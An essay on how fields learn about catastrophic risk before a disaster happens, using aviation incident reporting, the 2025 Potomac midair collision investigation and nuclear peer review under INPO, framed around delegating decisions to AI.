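# Learning before catastrophe: incident reports, peer review and simulation, and whether they can work for delegation to AI

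## Why some failures cannot be learned from afterwards

Much of what people know about dangerous technology comes from past failures. A bridge falls or an aircraft crashes, investigators work out the cause, and engineers change the next design. Somebody has to suffer the first failure, but the method works as long as enough people and institutions survive to learn from it. It doesn't work if nobody recovers from the first serious failure.

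Several fields have tried to avoid this problem by learning beforehand. Aviation authorities collect confidential reports of near-accidents, nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, and nuclear-armed states have drawn lessons from crises that stopped short of war. The same problem now arises with delegation to AI, which means letting AI systems make decisions or take actions that people used to handle or check. Companies and governments are quickly delegating more, with little experience of how delegation fails on a large scale.

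### The argument from irreversibility

Excessive delegation tends to correct itself when it happens on a small scale. Suppose a lender lets an AI system approve loans without human review, makes bad loans for a year and goes bankrupt. Rivals that kept their human checks take over its customers, so the average lender becomes more careful, even if none of the survivors understands why. Some will also read about the bankruptcy and tighten their own procedures. Changing what one does because of what happened to someone else is called vicarious learning.

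Both corrections need survivors and repeated cases. One bankruptcy might be bad luck, but if twenty lenders that dropped human review went bankrupt and only two of the others did, the difference would be hard to attribute to luck. If every lender had bought the same system and it had failed everywhere in the same week, no careful rivals would be left to take over the customers, and nobody could learn by comparing lenders that failed with lenders that survived.

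The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the extreme case in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a local group, or all of humanity) and by whether the victims can recover ("endurable") or cannot ("terminal"). The lender's bankruptcy is terminal for the firm but endurable for the economy, which is why the economy can learn from it. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. For such risks, Bostrom wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage would not work, so he proposed foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention in advance.

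Bostrom added that people formed their habits of coping with danger on hazards that recurred many times, such as poisonous foods, epidemics, industrial accidents and wars. Nobody has witnessed an existential disaster, so fear is a poor guide to the size of the threat. His earliest man-made example is the first atomic explosion, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but if it had, nobody would have survived to learn from the result.

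Strictly, the argument covers only outcomes that leave nobody to learn, but a weaker version covers many more. Michal Tamuz (2004) observed in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, a study of how industries look for warning signs, that some accidents are too damaging for organisations to learn by trial and error, and that such accidents are also too rare to supply much data. Aviation and nuclear power fall under this weaker version. Their accidents were terrible, but the industries survived and learned from them. Because their safety records reflect real disasters as well as warnings, we cannot tell from either record what warnings alone would have achieved.

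### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky spent much of his career pointing out the drawbacks of foresight. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written just after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that a technology be proven harmless before anyone may use it. He argued that first models are rarely reliable and become safer because users find the faults. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors remain. People can also imagine far more harms than actually occur, and a society that guards against all of them uses up the resources it would need to respond to the one it missed. He expected the expense to drive out small organisations, leaving a few large ones that would all make the same mistake at once.

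Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), built this into a general theory with two strategies, anticipation, which means preventing harm, and resilience, which means learning from harm and recovering in better shape. He thought resilience was usually the better choice, though he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short's 1990 review of this and several other books, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict the change well and also know what to do about it. His preference for resilience rested on what he called the rule of sacrifice, which holds that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks and some of them fail.

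The lenders fit that rule, but extinction does not, because the whole fails rather than just a part. Wildavsky relied on backups and competitors to divide up risk, and conceded that this works only if a part and its backups fail independently. Short called that condition critical, since large and closely connected systems often don't meet it. He also objected that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists discovered through research and monitoring, without a new accident.

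Wildavsky's objection still applies to Bostrom in one respect, because Bostrom asked for foresight without explaining where enough of the necessary knowledge would come from. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Wildavsky and Adam Wildavsky, lists three things people must know to anticipate a harm: what it will be, how probable it is, and which remedies work. For a catastrophe that has never happened, people may lack all three. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky saw only two sources of knowledge, experience and theory, and concluded that only theory is left where experience is unsafe.

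### Substitutes for the catastrophe

People can experience events that resemble a catastrophe, or make up part of one, without going through the catastrophe itself. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) is the standard treatment in organisation theory of how organisations learn when they have only one case to learn from, or none. It describes two broad strategies, getting more out of the events that did happen and simulating experience that nobody had.

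Organisations can learn more from an event by recording it in greater detail, having people with different views interpret it, and asking what it reveals about their own priorities as well as its causes. Accident investigators in aviation and nuclear power do this, putting great effort into each of a small number of accidents. Simulated experience includes near misses, which investigators can treat as accidents that almost happened, and wholly imagined histories. It also includes any staged substitute for the real event, such as a war game, a tabletop exercise, a computer model or a test environment.

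March and colleagues' 1991 paper does not guarantee that its methods will produce valid knowledge, better performance or even survival. An organisation has to agree on what an event meant and also be right about it. Staff can settle on a mistaken account of a near miss and, with no second event to contradict it, may keep it for years.

Different industries use the same safety terms differently. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A precursor is an event that completes part of the chain leading to an accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) treats a near miss as an especially severe precursor, in which one more event would have produced the accident. Some bodies define precursors by a numerical threshold. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has calculated the probability that events at reactors would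 have led to severe core damage. It counts an event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million.

*The Accident Precursors Project* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) describes practical advantages of studying precursors rather than accidents. Precursors are more frequent and cost less, the equipment is usually still intact, and witnesses may talk more freely when nobody has been hurt. The project's committee firmly believed that programmes for studying precursors often repay their cost, but it knew of no comprehensive analysis that had tested this.

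### From warning to action

Six things must happen for a warning to prevent a failure: a warning event occurs, somebody notices it, that person reports it, somebody else analyses the report, the analysis reaches people with the power to change something, and those people act. The same sequence applies to an airliner, a reactor, a missile-warning centre and a company that runs AI agents (AI systems that use software and websites themselves to carry out tasks with many steps).

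Each step can fail while the others work. Tamuz describes a near miss over La Guardia Airport in New York that air traffic controllers noticed but did not report, because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA had photographs of 79 missions, and in 65 of those missions foam had come loose and struck the craft. Engineers recorded and studied the strikes, but as shuttles kept returning safely, they began to regard the foam as an acceptable risk. On *Columbia*, a piece of foam pierced the heat shield.

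An ambiguity that the National Academy of Engineering committee found in every precursor that does not lead to an accident was central to the shuttle case. Two competent people can draw opposite conclusions from the same event, because the fact that something went wrong suggests danger while the lack of an accident suggests safety.

Other warnings are correctly identified but do not reach the people who could act on them. Staff at the US aviation reporting system noticed that skilled pilots were nearly losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. The staff had no authority to change the rules, and their findings did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency acted only after this kind of turbulence had caused several accidents. Tamuz describes a similar failure in a hospital, where pharmacists caught prescribing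 errors by telephoning the doctors concerned and carefully recorded each one. The pharmacy never passed the collected records to the doctors or to those who trained them.

Even if each of the five steps after the event succeeds nine times in ten, only about 59% of warnings lead to action.

Even when the chain works perfectly, a warning can prevent a catastrophe only if it resembles the catastrophe closely enough that acting on it removes the cause. Some failures cannot stop partway to disaster, so they produce no near misses for people to learn from.

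### An illustration with four safeguards

An example with invented figures shows how much this last condition matters. Four safeguards stand between a hazard and a catastrophe, which happens only if all four fail. Each time the hazard arises, each safeguard has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, independently of the others. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. A near miss, in which exactly three safeguards fail, can happen in four ways, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, so its probability is 36 in 10,000.

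On average, 36 near misses occur for every catastrophe. Occasions with neither don't affect which comes first, so the chance that a catastrophe comes before the first near miss is 1 / (1 + 36), or about 3%. An organisation that learns from near misses has good prospects.

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several safeguards at once, such as a flood, the loss of a shared power supply or the same software error in every backup. If such a failure disables all four safeguards on 1 occasion in 1,000, the probability of catastrophe rises from 1 to about 11 in 10,000, while the probability of a near miss stays at almost exactly 36 in 10,000. The chance that a catastrophe comes before any near miss is then 11 / (11 + 36), or about 23%.

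| Event that counts as a warning | Catastrophe first, independent failures | Catastrophe first, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three safeguards fail | 3% | 23% |
| Two or three safeguards fail | 0.2% | 2% |
| Exactly three fail, and 59% of such warnings lead to action | 4.5% | 34% |

Counting milder events as warnings helps a good deal, but it means reviewing more than fourteen times as many reports. The National Academy of Engineering committee described the same trade-off in real programmes, where a low threshold catches important events that a high one misses but can overwhelm analysts with false alarms.

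An earlier warning is useful only if it helps people find the right repair. The committee noted that precursor data can reveal hidden connections, because failures with a shared cause occur together more often than they would by chance. This works if the cause sometimes disables only two or three safeguards. The cause in this example always disables all four, so it never shows up in near misses.

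Suppose the organisation responds well to every warning and halves the failure rate of each safeguard, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20. Near misses fall by 87%, from 36 to fewer than 5 in 10,000, but the probability of catastrophe falls only from about 11 in 10,000 to about 10. Managers who see the drop in near misses have good reason to think the system is far safer. From then on, there is about a 68% chance that the catastrophe happens before the next near miss.

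## Confidential incident reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia on instruments because of the weather. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before it was safe to do so. The aircraft hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain.

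The crew at the other airline, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United, noticed the problem and reported it. United then told its own pilots about the incident. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary issue of the agency's safety newsletter, no system existed at the time for passing such details to other airlines. The warning therefore did not reach the TWA crew who needed it next.

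The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected incident reports from American aviation since April 1976. Other countries, railways and hospitals have set up similar systems, and there are now several proposals to copy ASRS for AI.

### Why NASA holds the reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to run the scheme itself. In May 1975 it invited pilots and others to report incidents and promised to waive most penalties for those who did. This went badly because, even with that promise, people did not like confessing to an agency that could fine pilots and suspend their licences, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a paper from about 1995 by Reynard, the system's director at the time. Earlier incident reporting schemes, dating back to the 1940s, had disappointed for much the same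 reason.

The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA does research on aviation as well as space, and it has no power to punish a pilot. The agencies agreed that the FAA would not ask who had filed a report and NASA would not reveal it. The FAA still pays for much of the system and offers the protection from penalties, while NASA receives and analyses the reports.

NASA describes the system as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent by design. Reynard accepted that compulsory reporting might bring in more reports, but expected many to be superficial, because people tend to write as little as possible when they have to fill in a form and don't know what will happen to it. He wanted people to explain why they had made a mistake, which investigators often can't find out after a crash because the pilots are dead or worried about being sued.

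The design seems to have encouraged candor. By the mid-1990s the system had received more than 297,000 reports, and in over 70% of them the reporters admitted human errors.

### What the penalty waiver covers

One of the two protections for reporters is a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, which bars the FAA from using a report sent to NASA, or any information derived from it, in an enforcement action. The FAA can still bring a case over the same event using other evidence. If a controller sees on radar that a pilot has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, the FAA can use the radar data.

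A separate FAA policy, Advisory Circular 00-46F, covers that situation. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose neither a fine nor a licence suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no evidence that the person lacks the competence or qualifications for the job.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
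- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

In practice a pilot can benefit from the waiver about once in five years, because the FAA's finding of a violation counts against them the next time. They can still file as many reports as they like, and the FAA cannot use those reports against them.

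The FAA narrowed the original waiver of penalties in July 1979 after a dispute over whether there should be a waiver at all. Reynard thought the broader version would eventually have ended the programme. He considered the ban on using reports as evidence essential, but could imagine a successful system without the waiver.

Both protections cover near misses and unsafe conditions, but not accidents or crimes. NASA forwards reports of accidents, with the reporter's name attached, to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Reports of crimes go to the Department of Justice.

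### From a report to a repair

Reports reach the system online, by post or through an airline's own safety programme. Staff date-stamp each report, and two analysts read it within five working days. Most analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics. If they spot a hazard that needs prompt attention, they send an alert, with the names removed, to whoever has the authority to deal with it.

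Staff combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail, but must do so early. Staff return the strip of the form with the reporter's name and address to the reporter, who can use it later to prove the date of filing. They eventually destroy the original report. After that, nobody can trace the reporter, so analysts can't ask further questions.

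The analyst codes the remaining account so that others can search for it. In Reynard's time the codes included "recovery" factors, the reasons the event ended as an incident and not an accident. After a final check, the record enters a public database. Reports that analysts don't select for closer study get only a broad classification and don't enter the database.

One alert from 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the loop. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy, told the Chicago control centre and gave a date for correcting the charts. Another alert that year concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. An airport official replied that the markings met the standards, but that the airport would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

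In both cases somebody outside NASA fixed the problem. Because the system is independent, it has no authority to correct anything itself. The FAA's delay in addressing the turbulence behind Boeing 757s shows that this can be a serious drawback.

### Fifty years of reports

By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. In its early days it received around 400 reports a month. NASA says it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, although in February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts.

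| Who filed reports in February 2026 | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 | 53% |
| Private and other general aviation pilots | 1,418 | 16% |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 | 15% |
| Military and other | 672 | 8% |
| Air traffic controllers | 266 | 3% |
| Mechanics | 260 | 3% |
| Dispatchers | 233 | 3% |

NASA credits ASRS with a part in several changes. One is the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars airline crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight such as take-off and landing. Another is crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and to question one another's decisions. NASA also says the collision-avoidance system that airliners now carry began with ASRS reports. More recently, the industry renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring", to make clear that that pilot also has a job to do.

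These are NASA's claims about its own programme, and in most cases it claims only to have contributed to the change. The claims are still plausible, because they all concern how people behave in a cockpit or what they fail to notice, and first-hand accounts are a good source for that.

The reports are much less useful for measuring risk. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that staff do not verify what reporters write. In the 1990s, the rules prohibited analysts from checking an account with other people. Reporters also select themselves. Fear of a penalty gives some people a good reason to file, and people who never noticed a danger cannot report it.

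The number of reports filed each year is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. They were back at 106,087 by 2023. An increase may result from more flights, more danger, an easier form or greater trust in the system.

No one can count the accidents that the reports prevented, either. "It is impossible to document a non-event," Reynard wrote, though he thought it reasonable to assume that the system had saved lives. NASA acknowledged the same problem three decades later in its anniversary newsletter. Any estimate of the effect would have to come from other evidence, such as statistical comparisons between airlines.

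### The Washington collision

We have a detailed record of an accident that reporting failed to prevent. On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter. It was the deadliest aviation accident in the United States since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

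The NTSB's final investigation report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), reconstructs the minutes before the collision. The helicopter was flying south along the river on a published path called Route 4. The jet was heading for the airport's main runway when the controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead, which took it across the helicopter's path. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, but they did not hear that it was circling because of poor radio reception.

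The instructor on the helicopter twice said that the crew had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, a procedure called visual separation. The controller agreed both times. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller also told the crew to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment, which blocked the instruction.

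Even without these mishaps, the route left very little room between helicopters and jets. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, directly over the eastern bank, would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. Further out over the river, the gap was smaller. Most of the Army pilots interviewed by investigators wrongly believed that staying below the maximum height kept them clear of airliners. In the 13 months to 30 January 2025, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on that stretch exceeded the limit at least once. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the limit.

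People had been reporting close calls near the airport for decades. The NTSB searched each available system for encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes in the area.

| Source | Close encounters found | Period | Who could see the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | 33 | 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | Airlines and an FAA data-sharing programme |
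| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 | Jan 2011 to Aug 2023 | FAA |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | FAA |
| Army near-miss reports | 0 | Oct 2019 to Feb 2025 | Army |
| Radar data | 15,214 | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | FAA and its data-sharing programme |

Some of the written reports described events and hazards closely resembling those of the accident. In July 2015, a report to ASRS described a near miss between a helicopter and an aeroplane circling to runway 33. Other reporters mentioned helicopters above their permitted height, poor radio communication, and controllers handling helicopters and airliners at the same time, as the controller was doing on the night of the collision. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, a pilot who had flown over a helicopter on the approach to a different runway suggested that Washington needed better separation between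 helicopters and airliners.

The radar figure of 15,214 counts every occasion on which a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. That is 1.6% of the 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in the period. Many of these encounters may have been legal, because visual separation has no minimum distance and the radar data don't show when pilots were using it. In 85 cases, or about 26 a year, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

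Airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year. Nobody has matched those reports to the radar tracks, so we cannot say how many of the closest encounters they covered, but they were frequent enough to show a recurring problem. The radar data could also show where the encounters were concentrated, and a map drawn from FAA data after the accident shows one of the clusters at the site of the collision.

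### Where the chain broke

Civilian pilots and controllers filed reports, but the Army's system contained no near misses from the area, partly because helicopter crews often didn't know about them. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system reacts to an aircraft without one, only the airliner's crew gets the warning, and the FAA had no procedure for telling the other crew afterwards. One helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its aircraft had been setting off these warnings.

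Controllers in the tower analysed the danger successfully, but almost no one else did. In 2013, after a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area, controllers formed a working group on helicopter traffic. Its members told investigators that they had proposed moving Route 4 east, away from the approach to runway 33 and over a motorway. In 2022 the group also proposed marking three danger spots on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided.

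The FAA's national safety staff, the airline and the pilots' and controllers' unions all failed to identify the risk. This was less strange than it looks in hindsight, because analysts relied heavily on airliners' most serious collision warnings, which instruct a pilot to climb or descend. By that measure Washington looked better than average, with 13.9 warnings per 10,000 flights against 21.7 nationwide. But the equipment suppresses those instructions below 900 feet to avoid false alarms near the ground, and aircraft on Route 4 and on the last part of the approach to runway 33 were well below that. Milder alerts still sounded there, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them.

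The FAA also had software that searched radar data for risky encounters. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it flagged 874 encounters around Washington, and the FAA's reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that the reviewers mostly asked whether anyone had broken a rule. That is a poor test of risk where the rules let pilots decide how close to pass other aircraft.

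Limited access to the data made matters worse. The airline could not see the radar-based figures, and data that it shared with other airlines took three to six months to become available in a usable form. The Army did not take part in the sharing programme. Even the accident investigators received only summaries of the airlines' confidential reports. Price (2026), who led the NTSB's work on safety data, recounted in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones. The promise of confidentiality that persuades pilots and airlines to hand over information also restricts who can learn from it. ASRS avoids part of this problem by publishing its records after removing names.

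Still, better national analysis would mainly have confirmed what the controllers already believed. They had found the hazard and a remedy more than eleven years before the accident, but the remedy was not added to the chart.

Investigators could not establish whether senior officials had considered and rejected the 2013 proposal or had never seen it, because they found no written record of the request or of a refusal. Under FAA rules, the tower's manager was responsible for starting a change to a helicopter route and a regional director for approving it. One member of the working group said the group had put the proposal to the manager, but knew of no formal reply. Another remembered hearing that the route had to stay "due to continuity of government operations or security."

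The request to mark danger spots on helicopter charts is better documented. It reached the FAA's charting office in 2023, and the office turned it down because "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement" and the specification for helicopter charts did not include them. The office kept to its specification, whereas Los Angeles airport had been willing to go beyond the standard when a report showed that its markings confused people.

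A yearly review could have caught the problem even without a proposal from the tower. FAA rules required regional directors to review every helicopter chart annually, but the agency could not produce evidence of any review of the Washington chart.

Another request failed in a similar way. In 2023, the centre that guides aircraft towards Washington's airports asked for a lower arrival rate at Reagan National. Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that, according to the centre's manager, nobody forwarded the request to higher levels because it was "too political". Arrivals were often too closely spaced, so controllers made room by sending some aircraft to runway 33, as the controller was doing on the night of the accident.

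In its finding on the probable cause, the NTSB listed the FAA's failure to review its routes and data alongside its failure to act on recommendations. I would put more weight on the second failure, since by 2013 the people in the tower had little left to discover. (The finding also blamed the placement of the route itself, heavy reliance on visual separation, and errors by the helicopter crew, the tower and the Army.)

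Non-punitive reporting offers little help at this last step. Controllers said they felt comfortable filing confidential reports and raising concerns with the tower's managers. But some other FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues. One safety specialist, who said she had been harassed for objecting to unsafe practices, would speak to investigators only after her retirement was final. The waiver protects a person who admits a mistake, which is different from pressing a manager for a change that will cost money or delay flights.

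### What changed after the accident

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision. On 14 March 2025, about six weeks later and three days after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB, it removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts. It later abolished the whole route. Any security concerns that had kept the route open did not prevent its removal after 67 people had died. The near miss in 2013 had given the FAA the same reason to act, but it acted only after the accident.

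By January 2026 the helicopter chart also marked "cautionary areas" for dense traffic, roughly as the controllers had asked in 2022. The FAA had temporarily adjusted the airport's arrival rate, and in October 2025 the regional centre had begun limited use of a system for spacing out arrivals. That system had been in place but switched off for at least ten years, even though controllers were trained to use it.

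The FAA finished a nationwide audit of its helicopter charts in November 2025 and set a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the necessary updates. It also announced a single safety management system to replace the separate ones in its branches. An FAA study of helicopter routes, published in April 2025, had covered other airports but left out Washington. The agency said in January 2026 that it had since analysed Washington's airspace in depth, but it had not given the analysis to the NTSB.

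The Army made it easier to label near misses as aviation events in its reporting system, but it still had no programme for monitoring flight data from its helicopters. Such a programme would probably have revealed how often they flew too high. The NTSB recommended that the Army start one and find out what keeps its pilots from filing reports.

Two of the NTSB's 50 new recommendations deal directly with how warnings are shared. The NTSB asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near collision while the data are still available, and to define a "close proximity encounter" objectively and publish every case in a database. The FAA already had a public database of near midair collisions going back to 1987, but had stopped adding to it in 2021 because of a software change.

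## Peer review in nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The worst accident in American commercial nuclear power, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, also had a close precedent. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and turned off the emergency cooling, but no serious harm followed. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake with a reactor from the same manufacturer and wrecked it.

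Aviation responded to this kind of failure with a system that collects reports but cannot make anyone act on them. American nuclear companies went further by setting up a body that inspects and grades its members and requires them to act on lessons from one another's plants.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so it must stay covered with water. In the type of reactor at both plants, a tank called the pressuriser helps keep the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. A relief valve on top opens if the pressure rises too far. On 28 March 1979, the valve at Three Mile Island opened as it should but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, though it seemed to show that the valve had shut.

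Emergency pumps started automatically. But the operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser and worried that the whole system was filling up, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was soon above the water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission, concluded that the pumps would have prevented the damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left them alone.

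At Davis-Besse, the pressuriser level had also risen while the pressure fell, misleading the operators in the same way. They were luckier because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they closed a second valve behind the stuck one after about 20 minutes.

Several people recognized the danger. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. In January 1978 an official at the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of error, and an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, sent his own analysis of the problem to both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. According to the President's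 Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, neither passed a warning to the utilities.

The warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island, who could have acted on it at once. In Washington, by contrast, controllers knew about the danger but couldn't get the route changed. The Commission found the same pattern as at Three Mile Island, which it called a lack of "closure", elsewhere in the nuclear industry. People raised and studied safety issues, but nobody followed through on them.

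The Reactor Safety Study, a large government analysis from the mid-1970s, had also shown that small leaks were much more likely than the huge pipe breaks that preoccupied designers, and could end just as badly. By its figures, an accident like Three Mile Island was to be expected within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run. The NRC made no systematic use of the study. The Kemeny Commission blamed a "mindset" in which the belief that the plants were safe enough had become a conviction after years without visible harm to the public.

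The accident cost at least $1 billion but released little radiation. The Commission cited one projection of 0.7 expected extra cancers among the two million people living within 50 miles. For the public, Three Mile Island was therefore close to a near miss itself. Even so, the industry changed how it was run only after the reactor was ruined, and not after the cheaper warning from Ohio.

### How INPO inspects its members

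American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. Every company with a licence to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. It is a private non-profit organisation with 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and a board made up largely of the members' chief executives. INPO described its current methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

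People who work at other plants do much of the inspecting. INPO has about 375 staff, some on loan from members for 18 to 24 months, and it expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. A maintenance manager from one company may spend a couple of weeks watching how another company does maintenance, and then take a few ideas back to their own.

INPO visits each plant about every two years. Full reviews, with teams of 18 to 25 people, alternate with smaller visits whose size depends on how well the plant is doing. The reviewers watch people at work and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies, which tests the skill that was missing at Three Mile Island. INPO also reviews each company's head office every six years. Between visits, its staff follow each plant's operating data and send the managers a summary twice a quarter.

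INPO judges plants against what it calls standards of excellence, which are often stricter than the legal requirements. It gives each plant an overall score from 1 (the best) to 5 and presents the results to the utility's chief executive at a closing meeting, so executives cannot easily claim later that they were never told of the problems.

The score also affects what the company pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own collectively, covers most large property losses at American plants. Its members have told INPO to share the evaluation reports with it.

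### How a lesson travels from one plant to the rest

Members must also report events to INPO. The most urgent reports are due within six business days of the problem's discovery, and complete records of routine events are due within 90 days. INPO's analysts screen each report to judge how significant the event is and whether it could happen elsewhere. If it could, they may issue one of four kinds of notice.

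| Level | What INPO sends | What members must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendations after a significant event, a critical issue or a worsening trend | Comply |
| 2 | Recommendations on a problem that many plants could share | Comply |
| 3 | Notice of an important event and its lessons | Review it and act where appropriate |
| 4 | Analysis of a notable trend | Review it and act where appropriate |

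At its next visit to a plant, INPO checks whether the response to the first two kinds has worked. The aviation reporting system has no equivalent check.

INPO's work on main generators shows the whole sequence and how the benefit can fade. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of serious generator failures doubled, and emergency shutdowns caused by generator problems rose from two a year across the industry to about five. In 2004, INPO began sending teams of specialists to plants. Once performance improved, it stopped the visits and moved the staff to more pressing problems. By 2016, related equipment was having problems again, and INPO resumed monitoring it.

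### What happens to a plant that resists

INPO can put a poor performer under closer monitoring and require a recovery plan, but it cannot fine the company or close a plant. If the company still doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive, and then to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that the institute had never needed to suspend a member, and that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance.

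The best-known test came at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little response. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO's president sent the company a scathing letter that blamed its corporate leadership, and made sure that the directors saw it. The company's president and chairman left soon afterwards, and neither reactor ran again until 1989.

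Peer pressure helped remove Philadelphia Electric's executives, but only after the NRC had closed the company's Peach Bottom plant. Until then, the company had been able to tolerate its bad peer reviews. People nevertheless cite Peach Bottom as proof that peer pressure works.

### Why competitors submit to it

The standard explanation comes from *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study of how nuclear safety changed after Three Mile Island. Rees argued that every operator's future depended on the worst operator, because another serious accident anywhere in the country could turn the public and Congress against nuclear power and ruin companies that had done nothing wrong. A well-run utility therefore had a selfish reason to care how other utilities ran their plants, and to let them inspect its own.

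Later events support his view of the size of the danger. Camacho (2026) recounts in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear building in the United States and led Germany to close its reactors, although neither country's plants had been involved.

The law also connects reactor owners more directly. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as it now stands, each large reactor must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident does more damage to the public than that covers, the owners of all the other reactors must also contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge. With 95 reactors in the scheme, about $16.3 billion is available for a single accident. A company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.3 billion because of a mistake at another company's plant.

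Shared liability probably does less to motivate peer review than fear for the industry's future. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act partly to reassure companies that claims from an accident would not bankrupt them, and the Act still limits what they owe. Most of the financial damage from Three Mile Island fell on the plant's own utility, in repairs, cleanup and replacement electricity, but the rest of the industry still reorganised itself.

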